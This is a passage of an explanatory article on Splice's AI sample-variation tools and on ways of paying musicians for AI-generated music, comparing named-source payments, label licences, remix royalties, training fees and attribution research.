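Splice's best reply is that a person has already made the important choice. The guitarist played the Jaded II loop, and the producer picked it from millions of others because they liked that guitar. If the producer wants the same guitar in A minor, AI helps them carry out their own idea, much as Srivastava's 2025 test requires. Producers have always chopped, stretched and repitched samples, and in her launch statement she presented the tools as an extension of "that tradition".

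Variations also stay out of the public catalogue. Srivastava's guarantee to Patel was about samples that an algorithm pumps out "for the mass market". If Splice had added 15 million generated loops to its search results, sample creators would have struggled to get their work heard. Making five loops for one producer doesn't have that effect, though they can still compete for the producer's credits.

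A producer with an eight-bar guitar loop still has to write, arrange and finish the rest of the song. Srivastava told Patel that some early users of Create thought it felt "like cheating" and asked for more control. Variations offers some control through pitch weights and a choice of scale.

These arguments are enough to defend the promise about the catalogue, but they give weaker support to Srivastava's broader case for human-made samples. She described using a Splice pack as a collaboration with the artist who made it, but that artist never played the notes a producer hears in a variation.

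### When nothing of the source remains

Splice has announced no minimum resemblance between a variation and its source. If a producer starts from the slow Jaded II guitar loop, asks for a major scale at 140 beats per minute and changes the pitch weights, one of the five results might be a bright, strummed part that no listener could match to the original.

Every part of Splice's defence still applies, because the producer chose a human recording, asked for the new version and kept it private. But the producer might have got much the same file by typing "bright acoustic guitar" into ILLUGEN.

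The original recording may still have shaped the result in ways that are hard to hear. Only a comparison with other guitar loops, like the comparison Kim and colleagues made for MixAudio, would show whether the choice of source made an audible difference.

If the source sample made no difference to what the producer hears, "starts with a human-made sample" would describe only whom Splice pays. The payment would still matter to the guitarist, since a text prompt doesn't identify anyone to pay. But Splice could no longer say that AI had brought the guitarist's idea to life. It could say that the producer had an idea and recognised the right result, but someone typing prompts could say the same, and Srivastava said she would reject their samples.

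The distinction between transforming a sample and generating one is therefore convincing only when the variation keeps some of its source. Splice could enforce this distinction by comparing each variation with its source and discarding any that differ too much. Some producers would dislike that, because they may want a drastic change.

### How people reacted

In its launch report, MusicRadar quoted Srivastava's 2024 answer at length and described it as "reluctance" to use generative AI, but didn't accuse her of breaking a promise.

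Most of the public praise comes from Splice's own material. In the press release, Ms Mavy of Afroplug called paying creators per download "exactly what the industry needs". KSHMR's remark that each tool would be a groundbreaking plugin dates from September 2025, so he was describing the Soundcheck prototypes. Splice has since reused it on the page promoting Variations and Craft.

Oliver's endorsement seems to exist in two versions. According to Music Business Worldwide, he said that Splice was working with creators "to ensure this technology supports artists, rather than replacing them". The testimonial on Splice's promotional page is almost identical until its last sentence, "This technology should support artists, not replace them!" Oliver credits Splice with ensuring this in the first version but only hopes for it in the second. Companies often edit testimonials, but the difference is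 a reason not to read much into either version.

There are fewer reactions that Splice didn't select, and they are less enthusiastic. In the late May KVR forum thread where bermudagold posted, one user wondered whether Splice would disclose which samples were AI and said they would probably cancel if it didn't. Bermudagold thought the tools looked like Splice's version of Arcade, a rival sample plugin. Only a handful of people posted, so the thread is weak evidence of what subscribers in general think.

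The user who threatened to cancel shouldn't see other people's variations, since Splice keeps each one in its maker's Created tab. Their worry makes more sense for samples in the main catalogue. Srivastava's 2025 rule lets sample creators use AI tools if they have an "authentic vision", and she didn't mention labelling the results. She also told Patel that it would be very hard to distinguish AI sound from other sound, and that she didn't expect watermarking, which hides an identifying signal in a file, to solve the problem.

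We Rave You's *Splice adds 3 new AI tools to the platform* (2026) raised a different worry, that AI music detectors might flag a variation as they would a track from Suno. That seems plausible, because detectors analyse the audio, which doesn't show that a guitarist was paid for the source. We Rave You asked Splice for comment but hasn't published a reply.

Unmetered downloads in Ableton Live have made bermudagold's complaint about cost less pressing for some subscribers, though Sounds+ subscribers still pay a credit for each variation. Unmetered downloads also slightly weaken Splice's defence, because producers who don't pay for each variation have less reason to choose carefully and can fill a hard drive with generated loops.

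### Splice Create

Splice Create, the DAW that Splice released for testing in November 2026, is easy to confuse with Create Mode, a feature from 2023. Producers can complete a song in Splice Create with help from an AI assistant named Rheo, but they usually finish a Create Mode stack in another program.

Most of the voice and text commands that Synthtopia lists are for chores, such as finding sounds, grouping drum tracks and applying effects, so they fit Srivastava's comparison with the running shoe. A typed request doesn't have to generate audio. Anthropic's *Splice*, the page for a connector between its Claude assistant and the Splice catalogue, lists a tool called "prompt_to_stack", which presumably turns a written request into a stack of existing samples.

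The program's generative MIDI tools are harder to square with Splice's refusal. They can help write drum patterns, melodies, basslines and chord progressions as MIDI, which contains notes but no sound. Synthtopia doesn't mention a source sample for them. Splice promises on its promotional page that "every tool we ship starts with sounds made by real people", but a generated bassline needn't start with anyone's recording, and there may be no sample creator to pay. The tools don't produce a finished song at the push of a button, since the producer can edit the notes and must still choose an instrument to play them. But a producer who accepts generated drums, bass, chords and melody has left most of the composing to the software.

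Splice Create also shows that the company's plans can change quickly. In March 2025, Srivastava told Patel that she didn't think Splice would compete directly with Pro Tools. Splice released its own DAW 20 months later, although producers can still export their work to another program. She had hinted at this in 2024, when she told MusicRadar that she sometimes wondered whether the DAW's traditional timeline was the best way to make music.

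The partnership with ElevenLabs may test Splice's position again. In Music Business Worldwide's *Splice partners with ElevenLabs to power AI music creation tools* (2026), Srivastava said the creator "comes first" in this "second wave" of music AI. Splice promises to pay the original sample creators every time someone uses these tools, which implies that each result will still need a source sample. If one of the tools worked from a text description alone, its output would be very hard to distinguish from the prompt-made samples she rejected in 2025.

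## How does paying for a named source compare with other ways of paying musicians for AI?

When a producer opens the Jaded II guitar loop in Variations, Splice knows whom to pay before the model generates anything. Someone who asks Suno for a sad acoustic song hasn't picked a recording, so Suno has to divide its money another way. Record companies have mostly chosen licences for whole catalogues, or royalties on remixes of a particular song. Adobe pays people whose pictures trained its image generator. Researchers are trying to measure how much each recording contributed to each output. That would let a company pay everyone involved, but the measurements aren't good enough yet.

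### A payee chosen in advance

Splice's approach is an example of what Kim and colleagues call input-based attribution. The software records which recordings went into each generation instead of trying to infer them from the finished audio. MixAudio, their own generator, can split the credit between two inputs, a prompt and a context. Its outputs take their timbre from the prompt and their harmony from the context, so it treats the prompt as a contribution to the recording and the context as a contribution to the composition. A Splice variation has only one source sample, so its record needs only one entry.

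Paying only the named source leaves out everyone else whose recordings trained the model. Variations can give a guitar loop new notes only because its model learned from many other recordings, and their creators earn nothing from the result. Usually none of them would have a strong individual claim to it, unless the model reproduced one of their recordings. A Munich court ruled on 31 July 2026 that Suno had infringed copyright in this way with six musical works, though the judgment isn't yet final.

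Kim and colleagues checked how often MixAudio reproduces a recording that its input record doesn't name. They used four programs to search the training data for close matches to 994 generated stems, and three people listened to the 171 stems that at least one program flagged. The listeners confirmed 32 reproductions. In 31 of these, the training data contained the same recording twice, and the input record named the right owner. In the other case, the input record didn't name the owner. When the researchers generated that stem eight more times, it came out the same way every time, but never when they removed the context.

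One case in 994 is reassuring, but it is a minimum, because nobody listened to the stems that no program flagged. The audit also left out bass, drums and vocals, and the three listeners were among the paper's authors. Splice doesn't appear to have published a similar check. If a variation of the Jaded II loop reproduced another guitarist's riff, the credit would still go to the loop's creator. *A Tutorial on Generative Models for Music Audio* points out that even an input record and an audit together don't fully account for training influence or what creators are owed.

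### Licences with record companies

Suno launched version 6 of its song generator on 9 September 2026 and retired its earlier models. Axios' *Suno launches new AI music models with Warner, BMG* (2026) reported that Suno trained version 6 on licensed music from Warner Music Group and on user data. Music Business Worldwide's *Suno launches v6 AI music models* (2026) reported that the user data records which of two generated songs people preferred, and does not include audio they uploaded. Suno has also started adding music from BMG and from artists who distribute through Believe and its subsidiary TuneCore.

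Whether the artist or the company consents to AI training depends on which partner Suno licenses the music from. Believe and TuneCore artists must opt in before Suno trains on their music, according to MusicRadar's *Suno has rebuilt its AI music models from scratch with licensed music*. In Music Business Worldwide's *Warner Music Group strikes ‘landmark’ deal with Suno*, Warner's chief executive, Robert Kyncl, promised an opt-in for artists' "name, image, likeness, voice and compositions in new AI songs". That lets singers decide whether users can make songs with their voices, but it doesn't clearly let them keep their recordings out of training, so Warner may have made that decision for them.

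Suno pays its partners a share of revenue, on terms it won't disclose. Warner can be paid without a user choosing a Warner song, and the user probably couldn't tell whether Warner's music had affected the result. In a staff note quoted in Axios' *Warner Music CEO says "creation-based" revenue for artists and songwriters set to grow* (2026), Warner CEO Robert Kyncl said that the company's artists and songwriters would share in the revenue from Suno's more than two million paying subscribers. But The Next Web's *Suno launches AI music models trained on licensed Warner and BMG catalogue* reported that labels were earning money from launch day, when there was still no payment structure for artists.

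Both accounts could be right. Warner may intend to pass on part of its income from Suno, while separate payments for products built around individual artists come later. It's unclear from either account how Warner will divide the money. It could use streams, the number of recordings in the training data or some other measure, and each would favour different people. Suno hasn't disclosed which catalogues it used or how much music they contained.

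In June 2026 the American Federation of Musicians sued Universal and Warner, alleging that they had licensed its members' recordings for AI without paying or crediting them. The labels replied that their existing labour agreement doesn't cover AI compensation, according to Planet Money's *The grueling fight over who profits from AI music* (2026). A session guitarist on a Warner record is in much the same position as a guitarist who recorded loops for a sample label, because each depends on a contract with a company that may have signed its AI deal without involving them.

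Universal Music Group (2026) announced its licence with ElevenLabs the day after Suno's launch. ElevenLabs will build a platform where fans can make remixes, mashups and new versions of tracks from "participating artists". The word "participating" suggests that artists have some choice, and Planet Money reports that Universal lets artists opt in or out of AI training. The companies promise that artists and songwriters will share in the value created, but they haven't announced what triggers a payment, the rates or how Universal will divide the money. The platform is separate from the music models that ElevenLabs already sells to businesses, so the agreement doesn't give musicians a share of the income from those models.

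### Royalties on a chosen song

Spotify's planned remix tool has more in common with Splice. A subscriber chooses an existing song and AI makes a new version of it, so Spotify knows whose song it is from the start. Hypebot's *Believe, TuneCore Artists Can Opt Into Spotify’s AI Remix Tool* (2026) describes an agreement, announced on 20 October, that would bring in artists from Believe and TuneCore. Artists first decide whether they want to hear about AI programmes, and those who do then decide separately about Spotify's tool. Splice hasn't announced anything as explicit for its sample creators.

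Spotify will pay royalties to participating artists and rights holders when people stream the remixes, whereas Splice pays only when someone downloads a sample. The original artist's royalties from a remix will therefore depend on how often people play it. Oliver would have earned far more from "Espresso" under Spotify's system, but most of the creators whose loops end up in unheard songs would earn less.

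Splice couldn't easily switch to paying royalties on streams, because it can't track a variation after a customer downloads it. Customers need to use variations in their own songs and release those songs anywhere. The remix services that the record industry prefers can count every play because they keep the music inside what Complete Music Update's *Suno unveils upgrade developed with “music industry partners”* (2026) calls a "walled garden", where users can share remixes but can't download and release them.

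Spotify has not announced a launch date, a price for subscribers, royalty rates or how it will split the revenue. The system is promising for artists, but they can't yet compare what it would pay with what Splice pays. Spotify's model must also have learned to make music from some set of recordings. Like Splice's payments, a royalty on the chosen song doesn't reach the people who made those recordings, unless Spotify licenses them separately.

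### Payment for training

Adobe pays Adobe Stock contributors for the use of their work to train Firefly, so a photographer can earn money even if no user ever asks for anything like their pictures. Adobe doesn't need to trace outputs, because it knows which files it trained on. The photographers presumably gave permission through their Adobe Stock contributor agreement, and the money goes to the account that supplied the picture.

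Adobe doesn't appear to publish a price per picture for training. Its contributor guidelines, updated in June 2026, do give exact amounts for a different kind of flat payment. A photographer who lets Adobe give a picture away receives four Adobe credits if the picture is free for one year, or ten if it stays free permanently, and Adobe owes nothing more during that period. When Adobe asks contributors for new work, it pays the amount in the request as "full and final compensation", and contributors must keep the details confidential. Neither set of terms mentions Firefly.

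A flat payment is simple and predictable, but if the model earns ten times as much as expected, a contributor who accepted a single fee gets none of the increase. Adobe could make up for this by repeating the payments or linking them to revenue. Either would still reward contributors for having work in the training data, whether or not users find that work valuable.

### Measuring influence on an output

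Attribution-based payment aims to reward both. Suppose a producer licenses an AI guitar part for 10 cents. Software would estimate how much each training recording contributed to it, and the company would divide the creators' share accordingly. There are two main ways to make the estimate.

The simpler way is to look for training recordings that resemble the output. A program called an encoder turns each recording into a list of numbers, and recordings with similar lists get high scores. But resemblance doesn't prove influence, because thousands of guitarists play the same four chords and the model may have learned the chords from any of those players. Results also depend heavily on the encoder. In Kim and colleagues' audit, a program designed to recognise the same piece in different performances found 29 of the 32 confirmed reproductions. CLAP, a general-purpose encoder, found only one,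 mostly because it matched instruments with a similar tone instead.

The other way is to ask what would have happened without a recording. Researchers train the model twice, once with a creator's catalogue and once without it, and measure how well each version predicts the same output. If $L$ is the model's error on that output, the catalogue's influence is

$$a = L_{\text{without}} - L_{\text{with}}$$

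A large positive number means the model was much worse at producing that output when trained without the catalogue. This measure is closer to what people mean by a contribution, but a company would have to retrain its model once for every creator.

Measuring a loop's contribution by removing it from the training data can also give odd results. Suppose two guitarists recorded nearly identical loops. Removing either one barely changes the model, because the other is still there, so each seems to have contributed almost nothing, even though removing both might change the model a lot. Splice's library, with millions of short loops in popular styles, must contain many such pairs.

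Because retraining is so expensive, researchers use shortcuts. Some measure how the trained model's errors respond to small changes and use that to estimate the effect of removing a recording. *Training data attribution in diffusion models via mirrored unlearning and noise-consistent skew* (2026) works in the opposite direction, making the model unlearn the generated output and then checking which training items the model has become worse at. According to the paper, earlier versions of this method rely on approximations and on settings that strongly affect the results.

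Han, Panahi and Tatar (2026) show in *ARIA* that such shortcuts can be very inaccurate. They tested four on a piano music model that other researchers had already retrained on many different subsets of its data. A method whose scores exactly predicted how the retrained models behaved would get 1. The best of the four got 0.318, and the others got between 0.089 and 0.149. On a larger audio model, where retraining wasn't practical, they found that some methods ranked nearly the same training tracks at the top whatever the output was. A company that paid creators based on those scores would send money to the same few even when its users made very different kinds of music.

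### A test with 22 catalogues

Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *What's a Credit Worth?*, tested whether attribution is accurate enough to set royalties. They trained Stable Audio Open, an audio generator, further on music by 22 artists. They then made 22 more versions, each trained without one artist's catalogue, and compared the models on 200 generated outputs. This gave them a true measure of each artist's influence, which they used to check two shortcuts for estimating it, EKFAC and D-TRAK.

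The two shortcuts were about equally good at ranking the artists, but their scores differed in scale by a factor of roughly 1,000. A company could fix some of that by converting the scores into percentages, but not the cases where one shortcut gave an artist a positive score and the other a negative one. That happened with several artists, including one with a 31-track classical catalogue that should have been among the easiest to identify.

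Zhang and colleagues then worked out what kind of contract makes sense when the scores are this noisy. They define the informativeness of a score as

$$I = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(\hat{a}, a)}{\mathrm{Var}(\hat{a})}$$

where $a$ is the artist's true contribution and $\hat{a}$ is the estimate. With ordinary random error, $I$ runs from 0, when the estimate is useless, to 1, when it is a perfect guide. Their recommended royalty rate is $I/\alpha$, where $\alpha$ measures how much the artist dislikes unpredictable income. A fixed fee makes up the rest of the payment.

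For the median artist, the noise was about 20 times as large as the real variation, which makes $I$ about 0.05. If $\alpha$ is 2, the artist should get a royalty of about 2.4% of the revenue attributed to them, compared with 50% if the attribution were perfect. Almost all of the payment should therefore be a fixed fee. At most one of the 22 artists had scores precise enough for royalties to work better than a fee, and at $\alpha = 2$ none did. In a second test, which used melodies and chords by 100 artists and 500 outputs per model, no artist had precise enough scores either.

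The study is small, and it measured only the music that the researchers added, not the much larger set Stable Audio Open had already trained on. The recommended contract also depends on their assumptions. In their model, a company interested only in profit would pay a fixed fee even with perfect attribution, because artists want extra money for taking on risk. Royalties make sense only if someone also cares about matching pay to contribution. But the disagreement between the two shortcuts doesn't depend on any of this, and it is a serious problem for anyone who wants to pay musicians this way today.

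No major music generator seems to have announced that it pays musicians according to their measured influence on its outputs, and public figures showing how much any musician has earned this way are hard to find. STIM, a Swedish organisation that collects royalties for musicians, has devised a licence that compensates them when AI companies train on their work.

### The guitar loop under each design

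Suppose a library has 1,000 loops, including the Jaded II guitar part, and trains its model on all of them. Producers license 1,000 variations, and the library sets aside 4 cents for each, or $40 in total. The numbers are invented to show how pay for the same loop differs between the designs.

| How the library divides $40 | 100 variations start from the loop | None start from the loop |
|---|---|---|
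| By named source | $4 | Nothing |
| Equally across the training data | 4 cents | 4 cents |
| By estimated influence, if software gives the loop 2% | 80 cents | 80 cents |

The estimated influence would probably be higher when producers start from the loop, but the table keeps it at 2% to show that software could credit the loop even when nobody picks it. If another method estimated 1%, the loop's creator would earn half as much for the same music.

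The record industry's payment schemes pay for finished songs. Suppose a producer builds a song on the Jaded II loop, releases it through TuneCore and opts in to Spotify's tool. If a fan's remix gets a million streams, the royalties go to the producer and anyone else with rights in the song. The loop's creator gets nothing beyond the original credit, because the sample was royalty-free.

If the song comes out on Warner instead, and Warner licenses it to Suno for training, Warner receives the money. The guitarist has no obvious claim to any of it, even though Suno's model is trained on their playing. It is also unclear whether Warner would have the right to license the loop for training, because Splice forbids subscribers from using its sounds to train AI models, and a label that acquires the song gets only a sublicence to the loop. A record company with thousands of songs built on samples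 would struggle to separate out the samples.

The loop's creator therefore does best under Splice's design if producers often choose the loop. If nobody chooses it, both other designs in the table pay more. Estimated influence pays the most in this example, but only because the software happened to give the loop 2%. A company could avoid such estimates by paying for named sources as producers use them and adding a fixed fee for the training data. That would fit Zhang and colleagues' finding that fixed fees suit contributions nobody can measure well.

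### Could it work for whole songs?

Splice's method can't simply be added to a text-to-song generator like Suno's, because the user types a description and the model produces a song without anyone choosing a recording to pay for.

Kim and colleagues suggest a way around this. Software could use the text to search a catalogue and generate music from the recordings it finds. If a user asked for a sad song with fingerpicked guitar, the program might select the Jaded II loop as the source for the guitar, and other samples for the bass, drums and piano. MixAudio can already build a song from scratch with one recorded prompt for each part, though the researchers haven't tested whether this sounds as good as starting from text.

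The cost seems manageable. A song with five parts would need five source samples and five variations, or ten credits, which cost $1 at Splice's standard Creator price. In February, Suno had more than two million paying subscribers and annual revenue of over $300 million, or roughly $12.50 a month per subscriber. That would cover about 12 songs a month at Splice's prices. Suno already limits how many songs people can download each month, so it could charge for the samples at download. But this would miss the many songs that people make only to listen to or share on Suno.

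The harder problem is that in a text-to-song tool, software would determine who gets paid. In Variations, a producer hears a guitar loop and chooses it, but someone using a text-to-song tool might never hear the source or learn that it exists. If 500 loops fit "fingerpicked guitar", the program's ranking would determine which creator earns the credit. The company could favour loops from labels it owns, or keep choosing the same few. Creators would need to know how the ranking works, much as they now do with search results.

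The chosen recordings would also have to noticeably affect the song. A company could attach a guitar loop to every request and pay its creator even if the loop had no effect on the output. Swapping the source and checking whether the timbre or harmony changes, as Kim and colleagues did, would reveal this. A loop can supply a guitar sound and a few bars of rhythm, but a sample library has no obvious source for the shape of the verses and chorus or the way a singer's melody fits the words. The model has to get those from its training data. Kim and colleagues' catalogue never uses vocals as a source, and they expect lyrics and vocals to make models copy existing compositions more often. For those parts of the song, the company would still need a licence or a payment for training.
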